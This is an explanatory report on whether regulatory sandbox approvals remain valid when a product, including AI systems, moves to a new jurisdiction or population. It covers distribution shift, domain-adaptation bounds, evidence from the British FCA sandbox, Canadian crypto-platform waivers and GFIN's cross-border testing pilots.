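# Do Sandbox Approvals Stay Valid When a System Is Deployed Somewhere New?

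## What a sandbox approval says, and what can change when the system moves

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product on real users for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some of the rules relaxed. The name comes from software, where a sandbox is an isolated environment for running suspicious code without harming the rest of the machine. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory scheme under that name in 2016, and other countries quickly copied it. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that tracks these schemes, counts 263 sandboxes of all kinds, 90 of them involving artificial intelligence, in 93 countries.

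A firm usually leaves a sandbox with some official standing for its product, which may be a licence, a letter, a report on the test, or permission to continue. Below, "sandbox approval" means any of these. A sandbox approval becomes a portable approval when somebody elsewhere (a regulator in another country, a hospital, a buyer two years later) accepts it in place of some or all of their own testing. Whether they should rely on it depends on what the test established and how much the new place resembles the old one.

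### From application to exit

The British scheme is a fair guide to the usual stages. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a firm submits its proposal with a testing plan, and staff take two to three weeks to decide whether it merits a full assessment. A panel of senior officials then takes another eight to twelve weeks. A firm that needs a licence for the test receives a restricted authorisation that permits only the agreed test, which normally runs for about six months. The firm writes a final report within three months of the end of the test and can then apply to have the restrictions lifted. Across countries, the World Bank found tests lasting from two weeks to two years, most commonly one year.

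The test plan contains most of what an outsider would want to know. The *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on regulation, lists the plan's contents: what, how, where and when the firm will test, who is responsible for what, which risks might arise, how to stop early, and which measurements will count as success. Regulators and firms normally draw up these plans in strict confidence, so a foreign authority that sees only the approval may not know what standard of success it was based on.

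When a sandbox test ends, the regulator may forbid the product, approve it under the existing licensing regime, or approve it on condition that the firm changes the product or the government changes a rule. Colombia's financial regulator gives firms that graduate from its sandbox a temporary two-year licence while it decides whether to change the rules permanently. In Malaysia, the remittance firm MoneyMatch left the sandbox in 2019 with approval to verify customers remotely instead of in person.

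Firms may also come away with something much weaker. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* describes an "informal steer", which a firm follows at its own risk and on which the FCA may change its mind. It also describes a letter promising no enforcement action, which lapses when the test ends and doesn't affect the firm's liability to its customers. In Australia's first sandbox, an eligible firm only had to notify the regulator, so it could truthfully advertise its time in the sandbox even though no official had examined its product. Sometimes the result of a sandbox test is a change to the rules themselves. The UK Government's *Regulatory Sandboxes* sets out planned powers to suspend legislation for a test and, if the test goes well, to make the change permanent.

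### Complied, did no harm, is safe

Someone shown a sandbox approval might conclude that the firm complied with the rules, that the test harmed nobody, or that the product is safe in general. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

Of the things a sandbox approval might show, compliance has the best support, because regulators routinely check it. But this is compliance only with the rules that applied during the test, which may have been fewer than usual, and it may concern the company more than its product. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *The Sandbox Approach* states that the authority "licenses entities, not products".

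A sandbox test in which no one is harmed is limited evidence of safety, because the tests are small. If the true rate of serious harm were one in a hundred, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none among 300 customers, so a test of that size cannot confidently rule out that rate. If a million people then used the product, the same rate would mean serious harm to 10,000 of them. A test can also be too short to detect harm. For example, a six-month trial of a lending product will miss borrowers who default in the second year.

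The conclusion people most want to draw from a sandbox approval is that the system is generally safe, but this is the conclusion the procedure supports least. The OECD says "a successful test means that the test ran as planned", which is separate from permission to sell. The FCA tells firms not to apply in search of an endorsement, but firms and investors may still treat admission as one. The Datasphere Initiative reports that participation in AI sandboxes is becoming a kind of badge of honour. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen notes that economists who studied the British scheme could not rule out that investors took selection as a "stamp of approval". She adds that firms volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators learn nothing there about companies that designed their products to comply from the start, or about those that deny the rules apply to them.

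### Three ways the data can shift

Even if a test was large and careful, its good results were for the people and conditions in that test. Those conditions may differ from the ones the system meets in use, a difference statisticians call a distribution shift.

A little notation makes the kinds of shift easier to tell apart. Let x be the input, meaning whatever the system receives (a scan, a loan application), and let y be the correct answer (ill or healthy, will repay or won't). P(x) describes how common the various inputs are, P(y) how common the various answers are, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is once the input is known. The whole situation is the joint distribution, which can be split in two ways:

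P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, classifies shifts by which part changes.

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A cat is still a cat, but the pictures are unfamiliar.
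- **Prevalence shift**, or label shift: P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. A doctor sees a lot of flu in January and little in July, though a patient with flu has the same fever and cough in either month.
- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) itself changes. A customer who asks for "a coke" in one part of the United States wants a Coca-Cola, and in another part may want any fizzy drink. The words are identical and the right response isn't.

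A careless test can have covariate shift from the start. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease. Its near-perfect score would have been accurate for those samples but no use to an actual patient.

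Concept shift is harder to detect because the inputs may show no sign of it. If every correct answer flipped while the inputs stayed the same, nobody watching only the inputs could notice. In practice, the kinds of shift also occur together, which makes them hard to measure separately. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes pairing inputs from the old place with similar ones from the new, keeping the total difference between paired inputs as small as possible, and then comparing the answers within each pair. This method still requires answers from both places.

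### The same test where the disease is rarer

Prevalence shift can make most of a medical test's alarms false even when the test itself hasn't changed. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and is given to 1,000 people in a sandbox where 10% have the condition, then to 1,000 people in a region where 1% do.

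| Per 1,000 people | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | about 8% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value. Writing π for the prevalence, it equals

0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

Overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so a report that gave only accuracy, or only sensitivity and specificity, would suggest that nothing had changed. The staff who answer the alarms would find that eleven in twelve are false. (It isn't all bad news, since the test also misses fewer ill people where there are fewer to miss.)

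If only the prevalence changes, the new prevalence can be calculated from the share of people the test flags, without diagnosing anyone. That share, a, equals 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), where π is the new prevalence, so π = (a − 0.1)/0.8. If the test flags 10.8% of people in the new region, the prevalence there is 1%. Dive into Deep Learning describes the general version of this method, with a warning that pure prevalence shift is the method's strongest assumption.

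Suppose that assumption fails because the new region's scanners are older and specificity drops to 80%, with prevalence at 1%. The test now flags 20.7% of people. From that rate, the formula estimates a prevalence of about 13% and implies that 58% of alarms are correct, when only about 4% are.

### The same error rates in a different crowd

Suppose a system errs for 2% of people in group A and 12% of people in group B. In the sandbox, 90% of users were from A and 10% from B, so the overall error rate was 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. In the new country, 40% are from A and 60% from B, so the overall rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%, even though the software and its error rate for each group haven't changed.

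Anyone who has the sandbox results for each group can predict the 8% error in advance by reweighting them. Each user's weight is their group's share of users in the new place divided by its share in the sandbox. A user from A gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and a user from B gets 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weighted error is 8%.

But this only works if the sandbox measured both groups. If it tested nobody from B, the weight for B would be 0.6 divided by zero, and there would be no error data to apply it to. If it tested only a few people from B, the forecast would be very imprecise. If the sandbox had 500 users, 50 came from B and 6 of those met an error. The standard 95% interval for B's true error rate then runs from about 6% to 24%, which puts the forecast for the new country somewhere between 4% and 15%.

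The method also works only if there is no concept shift and the people within each group are similar in both places. For example, different bankruptcy rules in the new country could make the same financial history a worse predictor of repayment. If that raised the error in group B to 20%, the overall error would be 12.8%. Reweighting would still give 8%, and no one could detect the difference from the sandbox data.

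### A bound with one unknown in it

The two examples have a general form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a system that gives yes-or-no answers can do after a move. The error in the new place is at most the error in the old place, plus a term for how different the inputs are, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both places:

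ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

Here h is the system and ε is its share of wrong answers. Its makers chose h from some family of rules H, for instance all neural networks of a given design. To find the distance d, take any two rules in H, see how often they disagree with each other in the old place and how often in the new, and note the gap. d is twice the largest such gap. The last term, λ, is the smallest value that ε_old + ε_new can take for any one rule in H. (When researchers estimate d from samples there is a further allowance for chance, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

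To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint rule. In the new place, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than in the old place, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. So h's error in the new place is at most its error in the old place plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h\*'s errors in the two places.

The sandbox supplies ε_old. Estimating the distance d takes only unlabelled inputs from both places, such as scans with no diagnosis attached. Researchers approximate it by training a classifier to guess which place an input came from, and the better it guesses, the larger the distance. Estimating λ requires labels, meaning correct answers, from the new place, because λ includes an error rate there. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) calls the corresponding term "non-estimable"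 without such labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points to a way of estimating it once some labels are available. Most methods that adapt a model by aligning its inputs leave λ out, as *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) notes.

λ can account for nearly all of the error in the new place. A companion paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), gives a small example. Closely spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The old place contains only the odd-numbered points, for which the right answer is always "no", and the new place contains only the even-numbered points, for which it is always "yes". The available rules are cut-offs that answer "yes" below some point and "no" above it. Because the two sets of points are interleaved, the distance d can be made as small as one likes. This is technically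 pure covariate shift, since no point has two different answers. Yet the rule that makes no errors in the old place is wrong almost everywhere in the new one, and λ is close to 1.

The same paper proves that without labelled examples from the new place, no learning method is guaranteed to work there if we assume covariate shift and only one of two other conditions, that inputs look similar in both places or that some rule works in both. This includes reweighting, which can help greatly in one task and do serious damage in another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the available data.

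The bound is a worst case, so it does not imply that systems usually fail when they move. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* shows that for very flexible families such as neural networks, the bound can be uninformative even when λ is small. It therefore should not be used in a licensing formula, but it does show which fact is missing, and that fact is often easy to obtain. If the true error in the new country is 8%, a random sample of 500 local cases with known answers will measure it to within about two and a half percentage points. This kind of testing, on data from the site where the system is about to be used, is called local validation.

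### What the data leave out

Error rates are only part of safety, because the harm an error does also depends on the users and workflow around the system. In a hospital where a specialist checks each alarm within the hour, the 99 false alarms per thousand from the rarer-disease example take up some of the specialist's time. They do much more harm in a rural clinic where every number in the table is the same but each alarm sends a patient on a day's journey. After a few weeks, the nurse there may stop acting on alarms at all.

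Equipment tends to change the inputs too, sometimes without being replaced. Dive into Deep Learning mentions traffic cameras whose lenses slowly wear. People also adapt. In another of the textbook's examples, a lender learns from its model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in trainers. Once the lender acts on this, applicants all start wearing Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. A short, small test would probably miss this because too few people would have learned what the lender was looking for.

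A waiver binds only the authority that granted it, so a product that was legal in the test may break a rule in another jurisdiction. Customers may also lose remedies for harm. The OECD wants test plans to provide for compensation and dispute resolution, so a customer harmed during the test may be better protected than one harmed by the same error after the system moves to a country with no ombudsman.

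Finally, the deployed product may differ from the one that was approved. Firms update software often, and an approval given to one version can end up attached to a later one that no regulator has tested.

### Accepting someone else's approval

Authorities can accept each other's work in two main ways. Under mutual recognition, they treat each other's approvals as equal to their own, so a product approved in one country may be sold in the other without a new decision. Under reliance, a regulator uses a foreign assessment as evidence but makes its own decision and is responsible for it.

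There is a strong case for regulators to coordinate across borders. The Datasphere Initiative finds that products from sandboxes often struggle to get into use in other jurisdictions, and it urges governments to recognise each other's sandboxes or at least align their evaluation methods. The World Bank thinks reciprocal licences can benefit firms, and that cooperation between regulators could stop a firm refused by one country from reaching the world market through another.

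Under mutual recognition, however, the 40/60 country admits the system because it erred only 3% of the time in its sandbox. Under reliance, that country's regulator can ask for the results by group, work out the 8% error rate for its own population, and demand a local sample in case concept shift has raised the rate further. It can do so only if the first regulator recorded the results by group and is free to share them, and confidential test plans are an obstacle to sharing. Reliance also takes time and staff that a small authority may not have, so the practical alternative to recognition there may be no scrutiny at all.

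These points lead to four questions about any particular approval. What did the regulator or the researchers test, and in which version? Whom did they test it on, and how many of those people came from the group that will use it next? What changed when the system moved, either in the data or in the conditions around them? Who checked its results afterwards against correct answers from the new place? Much of the best evidence comes from lending models, hospital software and medical devices whose approvals were not sandbox approvals in the strict sense, but the same questions apply to them.

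## What happened to fintech firms after the sandboxes in Britain and Canada

Financial technology firms, or fintechs, have been leaving regulatory sandboxes for nearly ten years, long enough for researchers to study what became of them. Britain and Canada both ran sandboxes in the strict sense. The British record is the longest, and mostly covers how many firms finished their tests, raised capital and stayed in business. The Canadian record follows one industry that kept its special treatment under the rules after leaving its sandbox.

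### Getting into the British sandbox

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria for testing in its sandbox: a firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK, have a genuinely innovative idea, offer an identifiable benefit to consumers, need a sandbox for the test, and be ready to begin. These are reasonable criteria for choosing an experiment, but a firm could meet all five with a few hundred volunteers who are very different from its eventual customers.

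Over the years the FCA has become choosier, or its applicants have become weaker.

| Period | Sandbox applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two cohorts (2016–17) | 146 | 50 | 34% |
| Launch to the end of 2023 | 629 | 172 | 27% |
| 2025 | about 95 | about 12 | 13% |

The totals to the end of 2023 come from the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. The numbers for 2025 follow from the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, which reports 194 applications that year to the sandbox and to Innovation Pathways, a service that advises firms without a live test. Of those applications, 49% were for the sandbox, and the FCA accepted 13% of them. Across the two services, 87% of applicants were start-ups with fewer than ten employees.

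A company can truthfully say it was accepted into the FCA's sandbox even if it never tested anything there. Of the first 50 firms accepted, nine never ran a test, in some cases because they couldn't secure the partners they needed. Among wholesale firms, which don't deal directly with the public, only 44% of those accepted by the end of 2023 tested their product. Among firms that wanted to turn investment funds into digital tokens, the figure was 25%.

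In the first cohort of the British sandbox, 75% of the accepted firms completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. Most firms with a restricted authorisation went on to get a full one. At least 40% of the firms that completed their tests received investment during or after them. These figures come from the Financial Conduct Authority, which runs the sandbox, and cover its first year. The regulator thought it was too early to draw robust conclusions about the effect on competition.

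### Safeguards that may stay behind

Every firm in the sandbox needs a plan for closing its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA adds safeguards to suit the product. It told some firms to hold extra capital and others to have specialists try to break into their systems. Qualified human advisers reviewed the investment advice that programs gave. Many firms that used a digital currency to send money abroad had to promise full refunds if the money went missing.

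These protections help customers in the test but make the results harder to interpret. If an adviser corrects a program's bad recommendations before any customer acts on them, the test measures the program and the adviser together. Suppose the program gives unsuitable advice to 5% of customers and the adviser catches 90% of those cases, so only 0.5% of customers end up with unsuitable advice during the test. If the firm later drops the adviser, or launches in a country where it hasn't hired one, the rate rises to 5%. The FCA intends its safeguards to limit harm after the test as well as during it, so some of them may continue in Britain. A regulator abroad would have to find out which ones continue and whether the firm plans to use them in the new country.

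Results can also depend on market conditions. One firm used a digital currency to convert sterling to South African rand. Every transfer took less than an hour, the fastest took about two minutes, and the firm's best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. The FCA also found that volatile currency values, transaction fees and a shortage of exchanges caused problems in tests of this kind. These conditions vary between currency pairs and from month to month. The firm's results are therefore weak evidence that transfers would be as fast and cheap between sterling and the Nigerian naira, or between sterling and rand after a large exchange had closed.

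The product may have changed as well: about a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort used what they learned to change their business model significantly before launching. (An American approval for the lender Upstart dealt with this by applying to one version of its model.)

### AI Live Testing

In 2025 the FCA started AI Live Testing, a separate programme for artificial intelligence. Firms try out AI services in real-world conditions, with what Towers (2026), head of one of the FCA's data science units, describes as regulatory support and oversight. Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI systems, provides technical help.

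The first group started in October 2025 and included the banks Monzo, NatWest and Santander. A second group of eight, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-reporting company Experian, began testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year. According to the FCA (2026), their systems include investment support for consumers, payments made by AI agents, and the detection of money laundering. The FCA (2025) had planned for five to ten firms in each group, but said it might take more depending on how well the proposed uses represented the UK financial sector. Including a range of firms and uses is helpful, but it doesn't guarantee that any one test will cover a wide range of customers.

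There is no evaluation yet, but the FCA has promised one for the first quarter of 2027 (*FS25/5*, 2025). The closest so far is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice published in October and drawn partly from AI Live Testing. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it focuses on the treatment of consumers (especially vulnerable ones), on governance, and on whether firms can keep their services running. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the risk that firms depend too heavily on their suppliers. Because of this dependence, a product can also change after its test when a supplier updates the underlying model.

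### Did the sandbox help, or did it pick good firms?

Independent researchers have mostly studied whether the British sandbox benefits the firms in it. In a working paper, the economist Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues compared firms' fundraising before and after they entered. Entry was associated with a higher chance of raising money, and with about 15% more money on average. The FCA, which cites the result without naming the study, puts the increase in the chance of raising money at 50%. A later version in the *Review of Finance* also covered survival and patents. Allen reports its conclusion that sandboxes help young fintechs raise capital and innovate.

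Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. They wanted to separate two reasons why sandbox firms might do well. The sandbox might attract and select better firms, which they call a screening effect, or being in it might improve a firm's prospects, which they call momentum.

They started with the 111 companies that entered between 2016 and 2019, and dropped those that were more than seven years old or had too little data. Each remaining firm got a partner, chosen at random from high-growth start-ups that were founded in the same year and industry but never entered the sandbox. This left 46 pairs with annual accounts and 38 pairs with fundraising records. The authors then fitted an equation of this form:

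outcome = α + β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls

"Ever admitted" is 1 for every sandbox firm, even in the years before it entered, and 0 for the similar firm paired with it. β therefore measures how sandbox firms generally differ from similar firms, which is the screening effect. "After entry" becomes 1 only once a firm has entered the sandbox, so γ measures what changes at that point, which is momentum.

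On raw averages, sandbox firms raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and 16.2% afterwards, compared with 12.8% for their partner firms. They also had more employees, averaging 22 against 11. But sandbox firms were already ahead of their partners before the FCA let them in, and none of the estimates of γ was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results were similar with up to five partners for each firm, and when sandbox firms were compared only with other firms that would enter later.

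Hellmann and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies treat firm characteristics. Their own model uses a single effect of entry, γ, for all firms. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect vary with characteristics of the firm that don't change over time. With one such characteristic, X, the effect of entry becomes γ + θX, so γ alone is the effect for a firm whose X is zero. Suppose entry raises the chance of funding by ten percentage points for half of firms (X = 0) and lowers it by ten for the other half (X = 1). Two analysts could then correctly report different results, a γ of ten points and an average effect of zero.

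Sample size probably matters too. In the simplest model, the estimate of γ is a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of raising capital in a given quarter. The published t-statistic implies a 95% interval from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about six. A 25% increase from 19.6% would be roughly five points, which 38 pairs of firms are too few to rule out. A 50% increase would be nearly ten points, which looks too large for these data, although the two studies' models differ enough that the comparison is rough.

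Timing also complicates any comparison of funding before and after sandbox entry. Firms told the FCA that investors can be reluctant to work with a fintech that has no authorisation, so a firm that plans to raise money in the spring has a good reason to apply to the sandbox the autumn before. Its funding would rise after entry even if the sandbox did nothing more than process the paperwork.

The safest reading is that sandbox firms were already stronger than similar firms, and that the sandbox may have helped some of them moderately. The FCA describes the 50% result by saying that sandbox firms are more likely to raise funding than their peers, which would be true even if the sandbox had only selected stronger firms and not helped them.

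### Firms that copied the result

The clearest benefit that Hellmann and colleagues report went to firms outside the sandbox. When a company entered the sandbox, more high-growth start-ups tended to appear in its industry two or three quarters later, and more of the existing ones raised money after a year. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. They tested nine time gaps for each of two outcomes, and one or two of those 18 tests would be expected to pass the 10% significance threshold by chance.

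One explanation they give is imitation. Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which let the public buy small stakes in companies, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify their own suitability by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform now knows the regulator will probably accept the same method.

The paper counts this copying as a gain for competition, and it may well be one. It is also a small example of an approval being reused in a new setting, because a later platform that copies the quiz relies on a decision about another firm's customers. Its own investors may be older, poorer or more likely to click through the quiz without reading it. If the quiz was already a weak safeguard, copying it spreads the weakness to firms that the FCA never tested.

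### Closed firms and missing customers

The survival rate of sandbox firms does not reliably show whether the sandbox picked safe products, because firms close for many reasons. One firm in the first two cohorts found that too few customers wanted its product and used its exit plan, a safeguard that let it end the test early and in an orderly way. The FCA reports relatively high closure rates among cryptocurrency and blockchain firms and links them to the volatility of that market. A closure can hurt customers, for example if the firm was holding their money, but customers who get their money back may lose only the use of an app.

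A firm's survival is just as hard to interpret. A lender that earns most of its income from late fees can be profitable for years because its customers misjudge what they can repay, yet it would count as a success in a table of survival rates.

The FCA's follow-up of individual companies has the same limitation. Its anniversary report includes "Where are they now?" updates on several former participants. It reports, for example, that Otonomos continues to grow, Globacap has launched and appeared on a list of fast-growing technology companies, another company has bought Nivaura, and Notabene is helping clients in Britain and abroad. A regulator in another country would want to know other things, such as how many customers complained in the two years after exit, how many lost money, whether the losses fell mainly on one group, and whether the product did better or worse than it had in the test.

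None of the British studies described here measures how well products served customers after the sandbox test ended. For a lending product, that would mean continuing to follow borrowers and comparing their arrears with those of similar people who borrowed elsewhere. For an advice product, qualified advisers would need to mark a sample of recommendations a year after launch. Neither method is unusual, but a fully authorised firm is no longer in an experiment, and nobody has a particular duty to report what happened next.

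### Allen's objections, and some replies

Allen thinks the lack of evidence about how sandboxes affect the public is a reason to doubt the whole policy. She argues that studies of funding and patents show that sandboxes benefit the firms inside them, but not whether anyone else is better off. Besides her point that firms select themselves into sandboxes, she worries that an agency that has chosen a firm, guided it through a test and taken some responsibility for its success may become a "cheerleader", a term she borrows from the law professor Deirdre Ahern. If the agency's staff also learn about the technology mainly from the firm, they may come to see the risks as the firm does.

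Allen expects regulators who want "their" firms to succeed to be unwilling to share what they learn with regulators overseeing similar tests. For portable approvals, this is the most troubling part of her argument. It would seriously hinder testing one product in several countries at once, and the authority that best knows a product's weak points would have a motive to keep quiet about them.

She also questions whether live tests are needed. A 2019 report by a United Nations financial inclusion office and a Cambridge research centre found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

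The FCA sees the same closeness much more favourably. Each firm has its own case officer, and the FCA regards this contact as the way to build safeguards into products while they are still easy to change. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes at length, argues similarly that a controlled test of AI can find risks before the product reaches everyone. Cornelli and his fellow economists think the extra capital is consistent with a sandbox that gives investors better information and reduces uncertainty about the rules. But they warn, and Allen agrees, that their results don't necessarily mean sandboxes are good for society overall, since consumer welfare and financial stability are separate aims.

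The FCA now rejects about seven in eight sandbox applicants, which is some evidence against Allen's picture of an indulgent regulator. But the rejection rate doesn't show how strictly the FCA treats the firms it accepts. One could test this by comparing how quickly it acts on complaints about former sandbox firms and about similar firms that never took part. Without such a comparison, Allen's worry about capture rests largely on incentives. The Canadian evidence is more concrete, because a researcher looked at what regulators did after the sandbox was supposed to have ended.

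### The Canadian platforms that kept their waivers

*Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines how Canada's securities regulators relied heavily on sandboxes to work out how to regulate crypto trading platforms, the websites where people buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. The platforms had a strong reason to join a sandbox because broad prohibitions in existing securities law covered their activities. The regulators used their existing powers to waive or modify rules for a single firm, allowing each platform to operate under terms set for that platform.

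The approach seems to have worked against the largest danger to customers, which is that the people who run a trading platform can steal or lose the money and coins it often holds for its clients. This happened to clients of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019, and of the much larger exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. Sarro concludes that the regulators' efforts reduced this risk.

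Regulators were less good at anticipating new risks. In Sarro's account, they tended to act when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or when it had already done enough harm to draw public attention to their apparent inaction. Safekeeping of client assets was a familiar concern because stockbrokers have always held other people's property, but regulators might not act on a risk specific to crypto until it had hurt many people.

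The rules got tighter in places. In the spring after FTX failed, several platforms that had not yet registered filed stricter written undertakings with their regulators to meet new requirements (Bozzato and Pardoe, 2023, *Crypto-Asset Trading Platforms React to Increased Scrutiny and New Guidance*).

These platforms kept their waivers after leaving the sandbox, and regulators went on supervising them through those waivers long after what Sarro calls their "(nominal) exit". In the usual description of a sandbox, a firm that leaves would instead become subject to the same rules as everyone else. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating in Canada under individual waivers, whose terms sometimes differed without public explanation. Global Legal Insights' *Blockchain & Cryptocurrency Regulation 2026* (2026) states that Canada has no specific rules for digital assets, and that its securities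 regulators have published guidance in staff notices instead.

The written terms of a platform's waiver did not always show what regulators would let it do. During 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value such as one US dollar, even though their own public statements had suggested that this trading was contrary to the platforms' terms.

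One of these platforms might truthfully tell a foreign regulator that it graduated from a Canadian sandbox and operates lawfully in Canada, even though it has permission not to comply with some of Canada's ordinary securities rules. The regulator would be mistaken to infer from this that the platform complies with all of those rules. In Britain, "graduated" would often describe a firm that had moved from a restricted authorisation to a full one, so the regulator can't safely assume that two graduates meet the same standard.

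A waiver isn't necessarily a sign of a lax regime, because its conditions may protect customers better on some points than the general law would, perhaps including the safekeeping of assets. But those conditions are terms between one company and its Canadian regulators. If they cover only the Canadian business, the company could open abroad with the same software, name and managers, and keep its new clients' coins quite differently. The foreign regulator therefore needs the current text of the waiver, a list of the ordinary rules it sets aside, and a frank answer from its Canadian counterpart about which terms the regulators enforce. It can then decide which of the Canadian conditions to write into its own licence.

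## The attempt to test financial products in several countries at once

A foreign regulator would have fewer questions about a sandbox approval if it had helped to run the test. In early 2018 the FCA proposed a "global sandbox", in which several regulators would let a firm try the same product in their countries, at once or one after another. The FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)* reports that a consultation that August drew 99 responses, most of them enthusiastic, from 26 jurisdictions. The network, known as GFIN, started work in January 2019. The FCA chairs it, and its membership has grown from 12 organisations to more than 70.

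GFIN has reported on two rounds of joint testing.

| | Pilot (2019) | Cohort 1.0 (2020–21) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that went on to plan a test | 8 | 9 |
| Firms that ran one | 0 | 2 |

### The pilot

Firms had one month to apply for the pilot and had to apply separately to every regulator they wanted to work with. The average firm filed four to six applications, and some filed as many as 14, according to GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020).

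The regulators assumed that "cross-border testing" was self-explanatory and didn't define it, so applicants understood it in several ways. Some firms offered a service that crosses borders by nature, such as sending money abroad. Others planned to test in one country after another, or to run the same service in several countries at once and compare the outcomes. Many only hoped that one regulator would introduce them to another so they could explore entering a new market.

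Running the same service in several countries at once is the most informative of these designs for judging whether an approval is portable. Suppose a firm tests one version of a lending app on 300 people in each of three countries, and it makes serious errors for 9, 9 and 24 of them. The error rates are 3%, 3% and 8%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance, though the pooled rate of 4.7% might look tolerable. Because the software and the test period are the same everywhere, the third country's regulator can look for the cause in its own customers or conditions before the app goes on general sale.

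In February 2019, each regulator assessed the applications it received against its domestic criteria, and in April GFIN announced the eight firms that would continue. The firms spent about six months drawing up joint test plans with the regulators through regular calls and emails. None produced a plan that satisfied every jurisdiction involved, so none reached the testing stage.

GFIN gives two examples of what went wrong. Some businesses were still in development and had nothing ready to test. Others had no partners abroad, which was a particular problem for RegTech firms, whose software helps financial companies comply with regulations. To enter a national sandbox, these firms needed a regulated financial company as a partner. A start-up with a willing bank in London might therefore need another in Singapore and a third in Dubai before it could test anything.

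### A separate yes from every regulator

Under GFIN's rules, a firm had to meet all the eligibility criteria of each regulator it applied to. The network had ruled out harmonising those criteria, saying after the pilot that aligning policy or law was not its immediate goal. Before the second round, participating regulators repeated that firms would have to deal with several sets of rules. This was realistic, since many of the criteria are based on national law, but it made a joint test much harder to enter than a single sandbox.

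If a firm has an 80% chance of satisfying each regulator, and the regulators decide independently, its chance of satisfying all n is 0.8ⁿ. That is 64% for two regulators, 33% for five and 7% for twelve. In the second round, some firms named more than a dozen regulators.

The rule may have been looser in practice. *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022), GFIN's report on the second round, first describes firms as having to meet every chosen regulator's criteria, but later describes them as going forward if they met the criteria of more than one. Under the looser rule, the firm that applied to five regulators would have a better than 99% chance of being accepted by at least two. However, it could test only in the jurisdictions that accepted it, and GFIN acknowledges that some firms could not test in the ones that interested them most.

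### Better paperwork, same criteria

GFIN called the second round Cohort 1.0 and defined cross-border testing for it as testing a product "across more than one country or jurisdiction". It also published a compendium of what each regulator supervised and required, because some firms in the pilot had applied to regulators with no authority over their business. Applications opened in late October 2020 and closed at the end of December.

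The most visible improvement was a single online application form. Firms described their business once instead of a dozen times, so regulators no longer had to compare a dozen versions for contradictions. Each regulator still judged the answers by its own criteria. Some, for example, admitted firms without a licence, while others required one. The form may also have made it too easy to add another regulator. The FCA and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) each received about 30 of the 38 applications, Hong Kong's regulator 26, Abu Dhabi's 20 and Dubai's 18, so the average firm applied to more than three of these five regulators alone. GFIN found that many of the firms that applied to a large number of regulators had not prepared for each one's criteria or could not meet them.

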